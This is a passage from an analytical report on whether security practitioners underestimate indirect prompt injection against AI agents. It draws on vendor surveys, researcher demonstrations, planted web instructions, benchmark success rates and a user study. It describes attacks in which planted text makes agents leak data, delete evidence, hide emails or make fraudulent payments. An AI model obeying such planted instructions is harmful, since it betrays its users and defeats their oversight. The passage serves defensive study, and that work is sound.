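Security staff are more likely than other practitioners to know the term "prompt injection", so researchers can use it in survey questions for them. Two surveys of security staff that used the term produced very different results.

In September 2026 the technical publisher O'Reilly surveyed 209 security professionals for Mike Loukides's *The State of AI Security* (2026). Markovic reports that 49 percent were worried about data leaking through commercial AI tools, and the same share about staff trusting unchecked AI output. Only 11 percent were worried about prompt injection. Loukides considers this low and cites a study that found hidden text meant to trick AI systems in about 1 percent of résumés. At that rate, an employer whose agent screened a thousand applications would receive about ten attempts.

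In August and September 2025, the security company NeuralTrust surveyed 164 security chiefs, chief data officers and other security leaders at large companies. It asked "Which AI agent risks worry you the most?" and 58 percent chose "prompt injection/adversarial manipulation", according to NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026). Only data leakage was chosen more often, at 62 percent.

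In NeuralTrust's survey, 58 percent of respondents picked injection from a list of six risks, only slightly more than the average risk received. The percentages for all six add up to 303, so respondents picked about three each, and random picks would have given each risk about 50 percent. "Harmful, inappropriate, or false outputs" was close behind injection at 53 percent.

The two surveys also covered different technology. NeuralTrust asked about agents, whereas O'Reilly's list covered AI at work more broadly, where a typical case is an employee pasting a confidential file into a chatbot. When O'Reilly asked separately about agents, the top worry was agents with excessive permissions or no obvious owner, followed by poor monitoring. Someone who gave the top answer may understand injection very well, because excessive permissions let a successful attack do more damage. The 11 percent figure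 therefore probably understates how many security staff worry about what a hijacked agent could do, even if few of them named the method of attack.

Darktrace, which sells AI-based security software, surveyed more than 1,500 security leaders, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) lists eight possible concerns about AI in the workplace, but injection was not an option. Exposure of sensitive data came first with 61 percent. "Model integrity risks", with poisoning and adversarial attacks as the examples, got 34 percent, and risks in the supply chain of AI components got 23 percent. No single percentage measures concern about injection, because a security chief who feared that a planted email would make an assistant leak files could reasonably have ticked data exposure, misuse of AI tools, software vulnerabilities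 or model integrity.

In surveys about AI threats in general, some respondents worry about attackers who use AI. Bitdefender, which sells security software, surveyed more than 1,200 professionals in six countries. SC Media's *Cybersecurity professionals cite agentic AI, LLMs, and cloud infrastructure breaches* (2026) reports that 56 percent named malware that uses AI to rewrite itself, and 54 percent named leaks of sensitive data into public models. The consulting firm PwC, however, surveyed 3,934 business and technology leaders, and Markovic's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026) reports that attacks on AI systems were the cyber threat their companies felt least ready for. This suggests that these leaders are not complacent about such attacks.

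None of these results distinguishes direct from indirect injection, so they can't show whether practitioners rate indirect attacks as less dangerous than direct ones, as developers would if they pictured every attacker typing to the agent. A researcher could test this without using either term by describing the shop's support agent to practitioners and asking them how dangerous two events are. In one, an employee types an instruction to issue a false refund, and in the other, a customer hides the same instruction in a ticket. If most practitioners rated the employee's instruction as more dangerous, even though anyone can write a ticket, that would be evidence that they underestimate indirect attacks.

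### Who pays for the surveys

Most of the organisations that survey security staff also sell products to them. NeuralTrust sells protection for AI agents. Proofpoint, which ran another survey in January 2026, sells security products for email and other workplace communication. O'Reilly does not sell security software, but it does sell training, and its report draws attention to gaps in skills.

A sponsor can influence a survey's results without inventing anything. People who already worry about AI agents are more likely to answer a survey about the dangers of agents. Asking people which risks worry them most also presupposes that some do. The sponsor then decides which results to put first. Netskope (2026), which sells cloud security, opens its edition of the survey of 1,253 professionals by calling "every AI deployment a security risk", before giving any results. Darktrace, which sells defensive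 AI, includes in its headline figures that 96 percent of security leaders think defensive AI significantly improves their capabilities.

Some survey headlines don't match the data. NeuralTrust says in its summary that 72 percent of companies "have implemented or are scaling AI agents", but its chart shows 4 percent scaling agents across departments, 10 percent with agents fully in production, 40 percent running pilots and 46 percent that had not started. The first three groups, which include every company running a pilot, total 54 percent.

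Darktrace's survey figures have a similar problem. Darktrace reports that 44 percent of all respondents were extremely or very concerned about outside AI tools such as ChatGPT, but it gives figures of 71 to 87 percent for individual industries under the same label. Adding the 32 percent who were moderately concerned brings the overall figure to 76 percent, so the industry figures probably include moderate concern too.

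These incentives mostly inflate stated concern, since a frightened customer is more likely to buy. NeuralTrust's 58 percent is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

### Concern compared with safeguards

NeuralTrust says that 73 percent of security chiefs are very or critically concerned about the risks of agents, but only about 30 percent have mature safeguards. It calls this the "concern gap". This gap seems to be direct evidence that practitioners don't act on the worries they report.

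The gap is smaller than it first appears. In NeuralTrust's survey, 29 percent of companies reported comprehensive controls specific to AI agents, 46 percent had partial ones and 25 percent had none. But 46 percent of the companies had no agents yet, so they didn't need such controls, though their security chiefs could still worry about next year. The companies without agents could include every company that had no controls. Twice as many companies had comprehensive controls as had agents in production.

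A fairer comparison pairs each worry with the control that comes closest to addressing it. The pairings below are rough because the companies that named a worry aren't necessarily the ones that lacked the control.

| Survey | Worry | Share naming it | Nearest control | Share that have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | Prompt injection or adversarial manipulation | 58% | Prompt injection filtering | 27% |
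| NeuralTrust | Leakage of sensitive data | 62% | Data loss prevention | 31% |
| NeuralTrust | Unauthorised actions or excessive autonomy | 47% | Role-based access control | 38% |
| Darktrace | Exposure of sensitive data | 61% | Data loss prevention | 54% |
| Darktrace | Model integrity | 34% | Prompt filtering or other input and output controls | 34% |
| Darktrace | Unauthorised access to AI tools | 39% | Identity or role-based controls | 60% |

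In NeuralTrust's survey, about half as many companies had controls against prompt injection as were worried about it, and the same was true of data leakage. This suggests that practitioners don't underestimate injection in particular. If they did, the gap should be wider for injection than for data leakage, which they have dealt with for decades. Darktrace found hardly any gap, perhaps because it asked about generative AI in general, which most companies had already adopted and had had more time to protect.

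The lack of a filter is also weak evidence that a company is neglecting the risk, since tight limits on an agent's permissions may protect it better. The 38 percent with role-based access control are therefore at least as relevant to injection as the 27 percent with filtering.

A more recent survey gives better evidence of a gap between security staff's worries and their controls. Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, who promote a framework for organising AI defences, launched a survey about different parts of an AI system in July 2026, and more than 300 security professionals completed it. Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report*, reports that respondents most often named the data that flows through a running agent and the credentials the agent uses as their biggest worries. Those two parts, along with the software that connects the model to its tools, were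 the least likely to have dedicated controls.

The category of flowing data is unusually relevant because it includes retrieved content, through which indirect attacks arrive. It also includes users' prompts and the agent's memory, so a worry about any of these would count. The security staff in this survey seem to have recognised where agents are vulnerable and still left those parts less protected than others, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the weaker protection.

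Zeltser's other results suggest two better explanations. Organisations most often relied on general security tools they already had, which may not cover the new parts of an agent. Responsibility was also often unclear. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared it with no main owner, and another one in eight said nobody had decided who was responsible. That last group was about twice as likely to report having no dedicated controls as respondents whose security chief was accountable. The group is small, and a general neglect of AI security may explain both the missing controls and the undecided responsibility. Still, the pattern resembles the division of labour at IBM, where developers left risks to whichever team owned the component.

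Many security staff also doubt the controls they have. According to TechInformed, Proofpoint's survey of more than 1,400 security professionals in 12 countries found that 63 percent of organisations had security controls for AI, but 52 percent weren't fully confident that these would detect a compromised AI. That 52 percent includes those who were only slightly unsure as well as those who were alarmed. Only a third of organisations were fully prepared to investigate an incident involving AI or agents. The other two-thirds may be unable to work out whether an odd email or payment came from a hijacked agent, so past incidents may be an unreliable basis for estimating the danger.

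Proofpoint's and NeuralTrust's samples both leaned towards senior leaders at large companies, who may have too favourable a view of their own safeguards. In a survey by SANS (2026), a security training organisation, half of leaders believed their organisation had a formal AI programme, but the practitioners under them disagreed. If leaders in the other two surveys overstated their safeguards in the same way, the gap between concern and protection is wider than those surveys suggest.

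### Why concern may have fallen as use rose

Strong concern among developers fell between 2025 and April 2026. Developers may have become complacent after using agents many times without incident, or they may have had good reason to relax because they had learned how agents behave and put safeguards around them.

Stack Overflow's other results show that many developers are cautious with AI, so they presumably still care about risk. In the April poll, 63 percent rarely or never let agents run without supervision, and 60 percent blocked agents from making system changes without approval. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), only 20 percent of those who develop with AI used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, which customers depend on.

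But safeguards could explain the fall in concern only if they had become more common, and Stack Overflow gives no earlier figures for supervision or approval. Many developers were already reluctant to use AI on production systems in 2025, when 76 percent of those who answered had no plans to use it for deployment and monitoring. One basic safeguard may even have become rarer. Darktrace's survey of security leaders found that 37 percent of organisations had a formal policy on the safe use of AI, down from 45 percent the year before, although the two samples may not be comparable.

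The safeguards also work better against some attacks than others. Requiring approval for system changes would stop a hijacked coding agent from deleting a database if the developer read the request, but it might not stop the agent from leaking a file of passwords, because that changes nothing on the developer's system. Supervision works only if the supervisor notices something is wrong, and experiments with users test how often people notice.

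Strong concern about accuracy fell by 10 points over the same period, almost as much as strong concern about security. Developers who use models daily will notice if they make fewer mistakes, because a wrong answer usually shows up when they run the code. That gives them good reason to revise their view of accuracy. They learn much less about indirect injection from experience, because attacks can go unnoticed.

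Some developers think they have seen attacks. *The Secure Path to AI-Powered Development*, in which the security vendor Snyk promotes an O'Reilly report, reports that 33 percent of developers have already been targeted by prompt injection. If so, many have some experience to learn from. But the figure may include harmless attempts and direct attacks typed by curious users, and it can't include attacks that went unnoticed.

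The parallel falls could also come from developers growing fonder of AI tools in general. People who like a technology tend to rate its risks lower, and the share of developers who viewed AI tools very favourably rose from 23 percent in 2025 to 32 percent in 2026. A developer who came to like agents because they made fewer mistakes might then also worry less about attackers, despite having learned nothing new about them. This would be an error even though the agents had become more accurate.

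Most likely, developers have relaxed about agents in general, partly for good reasons, while still supervising them closely. Stack Overflow could test this by comparing individual developers' answers. If concern is lowest among developers who require approval for changes, that would support the safeguards explanation. If it is lowest among those who let their agents run unattended, some of the drop in concern is probably unjustified, unless those agents have little access to anything an attacker would want.

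## How large the danger is in recorded attacks and in tests

Whether practitioners worry too little about indirect injection depends on how dangerous it is. Security researchers have repeatedly shown that such attacks work by carrying them out on products and publishing the results. They have also found instructions for AI agents that strangers planted on the web. Reports of people losing money or data this way are much rarer, although they matter most for estimating the danger.

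### Demonstrations by researchers

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, as the clearest example of indirect injection in a working product. In mid-2025, security researchers showed that an outsider could email hidden text to a user of Copilot, an assistant that works with a company's mail and files. Copilot read the email during its background work and sent out confidential data without the user clicking on anything. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. But the researchers were testing the product, and Cross names no company that lost data to a real attacker.

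In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. An injection could run unauthorised code because of how the framework turned the model's output into tool calls. Cross points out that the weakness was in the software around the model, so a test of the model alone would have missed it.

Four research teams attacked AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argues that the same flaw lay behind all four attacks. Only one, in which researchers used an email to plant a false memory in an assistant, is plainly an indirect injection.

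The security company Manifold Security attacked Anthropic's Claude for Chrome with another browser extension. Claude for Chrome waits for a click before it runs any of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check whether the click came from the user. A forged click could make it read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar, and it did this silently if the user had let it act without asking. An attacker using this method must first get the user to install an extension, whereas anyone who knows the user's address can send an email. The other two teams studied a poisoned model and changes to connectors, the add-ons that link an agent to other services. Counting all four as evidence about planted text would overstate that evidence considerably.

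In the broadest demonstration, the security company Zenity took over five AI browsers at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas in August 2026. Notebookcheck lists them as Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot Edge. An email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, and the victim never had to click. The agents acted with the user's identity, permissions and connected accounts. According to CTech, the results ranged from data theft to full control of the machine. Zenity sells security and had announced a $125 million funding round that week, so it had good reason to seek attention. Still, products from five companies failed in similar ways, which one vendor's carelessness can't explain.

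These demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but they are little evidence of how often attacks happen. Researchers choose the product and its settings, can try until something works, and rarely publish their failures. A rise in the number of demonstrations may only mean that more researchers are looking for attacks.

### Instructions planted on the web

To find attacks by people other than researchers, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. It looked for stock phrases that people use to address AI systems, then used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage seemed out of place on its page. People checked the remaining passages.

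Most of the initial matches were harmless, because security articles and research papers quote attacks to explain them. For instance, *Fooling AI Agents*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team, opens with a request that AI agents not follow the examples in it. A crude scanner could easily mistake that request for an attack.

Individual site owners wrote most of the planted instructions that Google found. Some were pranks, such as telling an assistant to change its tone, and others were meant to add useful context to summaries or promote the owner's business. One site's instructions were meant to send AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A small number were meant to steal data, and several would have deleted the files on the user's machine if an agent with command-line access had followed them. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed.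 It saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers were still experimenting.

Google rated the attackers' skill as low partly because it searched for stock phrases, which mostly finds people who use them. OpenAI has reported that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and a well-written false document may contain no suspicious wording. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, and it contains no inboxes or ticket queues. The sweep is good evidence that crude attacks on public pages are mostly amateurish, but it can't rule out better attacks elsewhere.

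The number of malicious pages Google found rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, it would triple in a year. Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

Forcepoint, another security company, published the results of its own search in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes one page that contained a complete PayPal transaction, with directions for any agent able to make payments. Another page was written to steer payments to a donation link on Stripe, a payment service. A third text appeared on many sites and seemed intended to test which AI systems would respond. Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought that templates shared across several sites suggested organised tooling.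 The article describes these as attempts and doesn't report that any agent paid.

Unit 42 found a more ambitious attack in December 2025. A scammer's page selling "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments, contained hidden text meant to persuade AI systems that review ads to approve the ad. If it had worked, shoppers who had never used the AI system would have lost money. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a working ad reviewer.

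Even so, Unit 42 describes indirect injection as "actively weaponized". It grades attacks from low to critical by what the attacker wanted, because defenders can rarely see which ones succeed. An instruction to wipe a database can therefore count as critical even if every agent that reads it ignores it. Unit 42 acknowledges that most earlier real cases had little impact; examples include job applicants hiding praise for themselves in résumés and academics trying to get favourable reviews of their papers. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against these attacks.

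The clearest evidence of criminals seeking money comes from two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes both. The first used false documentation for a Python library, which told coding agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a licence key, supposedly to fix an error. The same site also tried to cheat human developers. The second imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the imitation as the genuine site.

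Zscaler then sent its own agent to both sites in an isolated test, using 26 models. Four of them made the payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but no model did so when it could compare the fake with the real site. The test is unusually realistic because criminals wrote the attacks, but Zscaler gave its agent the ability to pay, which many agents lack.

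The attackers had also pushed their sites up the search results, so the proportion of bad pages on the web is a poor measure of how often agents read them. An agent looking up an error message opens the top few results, and one false page that ranks first for that error could reach most of the agents that search for it.

Some attackers are also more capable than the site owners in Google's sample. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) reports that UAC-0099 put an injection in a malicious script to interfere with AI-assisted analysis of its code. The target was a defender's tool, which has to read hostile files to analyze them. The injection mentioned a nuclear weapon, presumably to make the model refuse to continue.

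A month earlier, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents in this way. Such tools would let people with little skill reuse skilled attackers' work, so Google's finding from early 2026 may not hold for long. But criminals can develop a tool without hijacking anyone's agent, so the tools' existence isn't evidence of more victims.

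### Confirmed losses

Google, Forcepoint and Zscaler all found instructions that could have caused someone to lose money or data, but they did not trace any of them to a confirmed victim. Practitioners therefore have very little data from published cases for estimating the average loss.

Cross quotes an IBM figure of $5.89 million for the average cost of a breach caused by prompt injection. The average implies that IBM counted some incidents, but without knowing how many, or how IBM established that injection was the cause, nobody can use it to work out total losses or the probability of a breach at a particular company. Companies are also more likely to investigate expensive breaches and estimate their cost, so the average may be a poor guide to ordinary cases.

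Cross also mentions the theft of $40 million from the cryptocurrency company Step Finance in January 2026. The attackers took over executives' devices and emptied the company's wallets. Cross acknowledges that no AI agent was involved, but a hurried reader could still think that injection caused the loss.

Confirmed losses may be few because few attacks succeed, or because many successful attacks go unnoticed. Victims may also notice an attack but not report it, and investigators may misidentify the cause, since a hijacked agent's actions can look like the user's mistake or the work of someone with a stolen password.

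The shortage of cases is better evidence about large losses than about small ones. A company would struggle to hide a $40 million theft, so thefts of that size through hijacked agents are probably rare, but a fraudulent $3 payment could go unnoticed thousands of times. Published losses therefore partly support practitioners who expect little harm, but they can't show whether small thefts and undetected leaks are common.

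### How often attacks succeed in tests

Tests avoid the problem of unnoticed attacks, because the tester knows which documents contain an attack and can check what the agent did. In a public red-teaming competition, people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents through planted content, with success rates of up to 8.5 percent. These rates include the contestants' failed drafts, so a criminal who reused wording that worked could succeed more often, at least until the developer trained the model to resist it.

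OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect attacks in OpenAI's own tests, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate fell from 3.77 percent to 0.21 percent, or by a factor of 18. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its other models.

The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on direct attacks. The rates in the first two rows for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, are calculated from Cross's figures.

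| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's direct attacks | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% | 2.87% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan's indirect attacks, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | – | 8.5% |
| Instructions planted on a message board | 52% | 11% | 0% |

GPT-6 Sol appears much more robust to direct attacks (99.99 percent) than to indirect ones (97.13 percent), but the second figure deserves some caution. Cross took it from a blog called CellCog, which had analysed OpenAI's card. Cross also dates the results to October 7, although OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol to the card on September 22. In its text, OpenAI says only that GPT-6 Sol improved substantially on both tests. The figures for Astra are firmer because OpenAI states them directly.

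Even if both of GPT-6 Sol's scores are right, the tests aren't comparable. In the direct test, a user tries to override instructions from the developer or OpenAI. In the indirect test, a third party uses text to try to make an agent do something its user didn't ask for. The tests use different attacks and tasks, and a success means something different in each. Some of the 2.86-point difference, which Cross treats as the gap between the model's direct and indirect defences, may reflect harder attacks in the second test. To isolate the effect of the attack's route, a tester would have to give the agent the same harmful goal in equally persuasive text, once from the user and once in a document.

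The scores are still relevant to how developers picture the attacker. A developer who saw only the result for direct attacks would think the problem was almost solved, and might not realise that the test covered attacks typed by the user.

OpenAI trained Astra with attacks from the same kind of automated attacker that it used in the test, so the 18-fold improvement may partly reflect familiarity with such attacks. In an outside test, the improvement was still large, but only about threefold. The company Gray Swan collected 1,810 attacks from its public contests and tried them on agents that wrote code, used tools or operated a computer. The chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a scenario fell from 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5 percent for Astra.

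Gray Swan's 8.5 percent for Astra happens to match the highest rate in the competition, but it measures something else. If each attempt in a scenario had the same independent chance p of success, 15 attempts would give

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.085

which makes p about 0.6 percent. In practice some scenarios are easier to attack than others, and the average chance per attempt would then be higher than 0.6 percent. Either way, a single attempt on Astra would probably be much less likely to succeed than one on the weakest model in the competition.

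The message board test shows how much a model's failure rate depends on the scenario. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task and let them find a board with messages urging them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. It designed and repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the planted instructions 52 percent of the time, although fewer than 4 percent of GPT-Red's indirect attacks had succeeded against it. Each number applies only to the attacks used, and the model has no true failure rate independent of them.

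Attack success depends on the attacker as well as the scenario. OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a copy of an earlier indirect-injection arena, where it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human red-teamers. A competition among people may therefore greatly understate what an attacker with a specialised model could do.

In some recent tests, no attacks succeeded. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced "dots", agents based on Astra that run continuously and handle their users' email. The company ran 100 simulations, and in each one an agent received 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks worked. OpenAI then let the attacker rewrite a single email in response to the agent's behaviour, and none of 2,638 valid attempts worked either.

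If all 16,600 attacks had been independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.02 percent with 95 percent confidence. But the attacks came from one generator in 100 batches. If each batch is treated as one trial, the chance that at least one attack in a batch succeeds could be as high as 3 percent. OpenAI's human testers also found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the agents' instructions and retested selected scenarios, but it was still working on known vulnerabilities at launch. It said attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive users or advanced techniques.

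Willison describes a similar result from outside OpenAI. People made 6,000 attempts to get an email agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret, and all failed. The result surprised him, and he thinks the laboratories' training has made injection much harder. He still advises against using an agent in a production system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

An ordinary planted instruction probably worked well under 1 percent of the time against the best models of September 2026. That is far below the competition's upper figure, so practitioners who became less worried about these models had good reason. But many agents run on older or cheaper models, as Zscaler's test of 26 of them illustrates, and a practitioner who applies Astra's score to such an agent would underestimate the danger.

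### Why most users may never see a successful attack

A success rate gives the danger of one attack. The danger over a year also depends on how much an agent reads and how often attacks turn up in it. Let q be the share of items that carry an attack, p the chance that an attack succeeds, and n the number of items the agent reads. Each item then has a chance qp of hijacking the agent, and a chance 1 − qp of doing no harm. If the items are independent, the chance that all n do no harm is (1 − qp)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one successful attack is

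P = 1 − (1 − qp)ⁿ

Suppose one item in 10,000 carries an attack, 3 percent of attacks succeed, and an agent reads 10,000 items a year, or about 27 a day. Then the chance that any one item hijacks the agent, qp, is 3 in a million, and the chance of at least one hijacking in the year, P, is 2.96 percent. Across 100,000 such agents, attackers would hijack about 3,000. As a check, the agents together would read a billion items, including 100,000 attacks, and 3 percent of those is 3,000.

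About 97 percent of users would therefore get through the year without a successful attack on their agent. An office of ten such users would have a 74 percent chance of no successful attacks. If people judge danger by the cases they can recall, those in most such offices would conclude that there was no danger. They would be nearly right about their own risk but unaware that attackers had hijacked thousands of agents elsewhere.

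The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Attacks among items read | Success rate | Items read per agent | Chance for one agent | Hijacked among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 10,000 | 2.96% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.21% | 10,000 | 0.21% | about 210 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.21% | 100,000 | 2.1% | about 2,100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.21% | 100,000 | 19% | about 19,000 |

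The second row uses Astra's success rate on OpenAI's indirect test, which lowers the number of hijacked agents by 93 percent. In the third row the agents read ten times as much, which cancels most of that gain. If attacks also become ten times as common, as in the last row, the better model is in much more danger than the weaker one in the first row. Users who rely on a safer model to read more for them can therefore lose the benefit even if the model stays the same.

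Independence is a strong assumption, because many agents run on the same model and wording that hijacks one will probably work on others. This makes the number of hijacked agents much less predictable, although the expected number stays the same as long as each agent's own chance does. With fully independent agents, the total in the first example would almost certainly fall between 2,800 and 3,200. If all 100,000 agents were instead certain to be hijacked or spared together, there would be a 97 percent chance that none was hijacked and a 3 percent chance that all of them were, so several years without a hijacking would be poor evidence of safety.

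Successful attacks can also cause more attacks. Cross reports that, in simulations, OpenAI's red team found injections that made agents copy the planted text into their own emails, files and Slack messages. Other agents would then read those, so q would rise after the first success. The formula has no term for this, so it would give too low a figure.

Other departures from the assumptions reduce the danger. A developer may block an attack after the first reports, which lowers p for every agent that reads it later. Agents also differ in exposure. One that reads only its owner's notes has almost no chance of meeting an attack, while one that browses unfamiliar sites has a higher chance than average. As a result, the same number of attacks hits fewer agents, because some are hijacked more than once.

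The least certain number is q. We can't estimate it from Google's sweep without counts, and one in 10,000 is only an illustration. Attacks are much more common in some settings, such as résumés, where Loukides mentioned a rate of 1 percent. If 3 percent of those attacks worked, an agent that screened 1,000 applications would have a 26 percent chance of obeying at least one.

The shop's support agent could be at either extreme. If it handled 10,000 tickets a year and one in 10,000 contained an attack with a 3 percent chance of success, the shop would pay one fraudulent refund about every 33 years, and hardly any precaution would be worth its cost. In the earlier example, there were 20 successful frauds a year, which would take nearly 700 attempts at the same success rate. Random mischief wouldn't produce that many, but a group of people sharing a successful trick might.

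A practitioner's estimate can therefore be reasonable for one agent and far too low for another running on the same model. Companies that operate many agents are best placed to measure q instead of assuming it, because they can check the emails, pages and files their agents read. They could then publish the share that contained an attack for each kind of source, along with how often the agents obeyed those attacks.

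## Whether users notice when an agent has been hijacked

People often correct a mistaken view of a danger after it harms them. With indirect injection, they can do so only if they notice the attack. A shop employee who notices that the support agent has paid an odd refund may read the tickets more carefully from then on, but one who misses it may come to trust the agent more.

Users sometimes see almost no sign that an agent has been hijacked. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the paper on the public competition with 272,000 attempts, an assistant checks a user's inbox for urgent messages. A marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets an ordinary-looking summary and misses the deadline.

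### An experiment with hijacked agents

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how often people notice such attacks. They recruited 303 people through the online platform Prolific and paid them €9 an hour to work with AI agents on realistic tasks. More than half used language models every day, and 119 worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each person did three of the nine tasks below in a session of about 40 minutes. The researchers had sabotaged the agents and did not tell participants beforehand.

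| Task | What the attack corrupts | What the researchers planted | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write cover letters | What the agent perceives | White text in a job advertisement | Spelled "University" as "Universität" |
| Choose a job candidate | What it perceives | An invisible layer in a résumé | Ranked that candidate too high |
| Write a medical report | What it perceives | Hidden text in a depression questionnaire | Reported a dangerously high score |
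| Assess a programmer's code | What it perceives | A comment in the code | Gave a flawed assessment |
| Answer a question from the web | What it perceives | Instructions on the top search result | Stopped searching and invented citations |
| Suggest a software library | What it remembers | A false guide in its knowledge base | Recommended a malicious package |
| Answer email | What it remembers | Instructions in an email | Sent out private data and deleted the evidence |
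| Book a medical appointment and a flight | What it remembers | Nothing; the agent mixed up the two bookings | Put the user's heart surgery in the flight booking |
| Compare taxi fares | What it does | An instruction in a tool's description | Added $10 to a competitor's price |

In every task except the flight task, the agent misbehaved because of text that someone other than the user could have planted. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an older model. The attacks worked 98.9 percent of the time in preliminary tests, so almost every participant probably saw an agent misbehave.

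Participants also received one of three warnings: a notice at the start, a small reminder beside every reply, or an alert that interrupted them when the agent produced something suspicious. A questionnaire then asked whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" during each task. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing the attack. They counted the attack as correctly identified if the participant could also describe how it worked.

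### How many attacks people noticed

Before the tasks, 97.0 percent of participants said they trusted AI systems at least moderately to do tasks accurately, and 75.3 percent felt confident they could spot problems. About three-quarters said they often or always checked the results. Yet participants who saw only the notice at the start noticed 8.6 percent of the attacks and correctly identified 2.7 percent. In about two-thirds of the cases counted as noticing, the person suspected something but couldn't say what the attack was.

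Li and colleagues present the 8.6 percent as a share of participants, but it fits only a share of encounters with attacks, because no whole number of people in the group of 183 gives that percentage. At three tasks each, the group had 549 encounters. Participants noticed 47 of these, or 8.6 percent, and correctly identified 15. Across all three warnings, 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 percent, noticed at least one attack. More people therefore noticed an attack than the 8.6 percent figure suggests, although participants still missed the great majority of attacks.

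The true rate of noticing could be lower than 8.6 percent. Every task contained an attack, so we can't tell from the study how many people would have reported something unusual about an agent that hadn't been hijacked, since those make mistakes too. The questionnaire may also have alerted participants. The published example, for the cover letter task, later tells the participant about the manipulation. If the other questionnaires did the same, people had good reason to be suspicious when they answered questions about their second and third tasks.

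The rate could also be too low, because some participants may have seen the effect of an attack but not thought it worth mentioning. For instance, "Universität" in a cover letter looks like a typing error. Participants could detect other attacks only with a separate check, such as looking up the competitor's price elsewhere to discover the false taxi fare.

### Whether technical expertise helps

IT professionals noticed a smaller share of attacks than everyone else under all three warnings:

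| Warning | IT professionals | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 6.8% (69 people) | 9.6% (114 people) |
| Reminder beside every reply | 18.4% (29 people) | 21.5% (31 people) |
| Alert that interrupts | 22.2% (21 people) | 26.5% (39 people) |

Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They suggest that professionals use their knowledge to judge the quality of an agent's output and assume the agent reached it honestly.

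The difference between IT professionals and everyone else could be due to chance. The percentages work out to 44 of 357 attacks noticed by IT professionals (12 percent) and 84 of 552 by everyone else (15 percent). If there were no real difference between the groups, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in five, even if each person's three answers were independent.

The results for the code tasks look more dramatic, but they may rest on very few people. With only the notice at the start, none of the IT professionals noticed the malicious package recommendation, compared with 8.1 percent of other users. For the misleading code assessment, the rates were 9.1 and 13.5 percent. Li and colleagues don't give the group sizes for these two tasks or test the differences, but the percentages fit 22 professionals and 37 others, which would make the 8.1 percent three people. If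 noticing were unrelated to profession, all three would be non-professionals about 24 percent of the time. The researchers also steered participants with coding experience towards these tasks, so the "general users" who did them were probably not novices.

The results make it unlikely that a technical background gives people a large advantage in noticing attacks. Participants who felt confident about spotting problems noticed 8.0 percent of attacks and the less confident noticed 8.9 percent, a difference well within chance. An IT worker with optimism bias could therefore feel well protected and still miss as many attacks as anyone else.

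### Trust in a delegate

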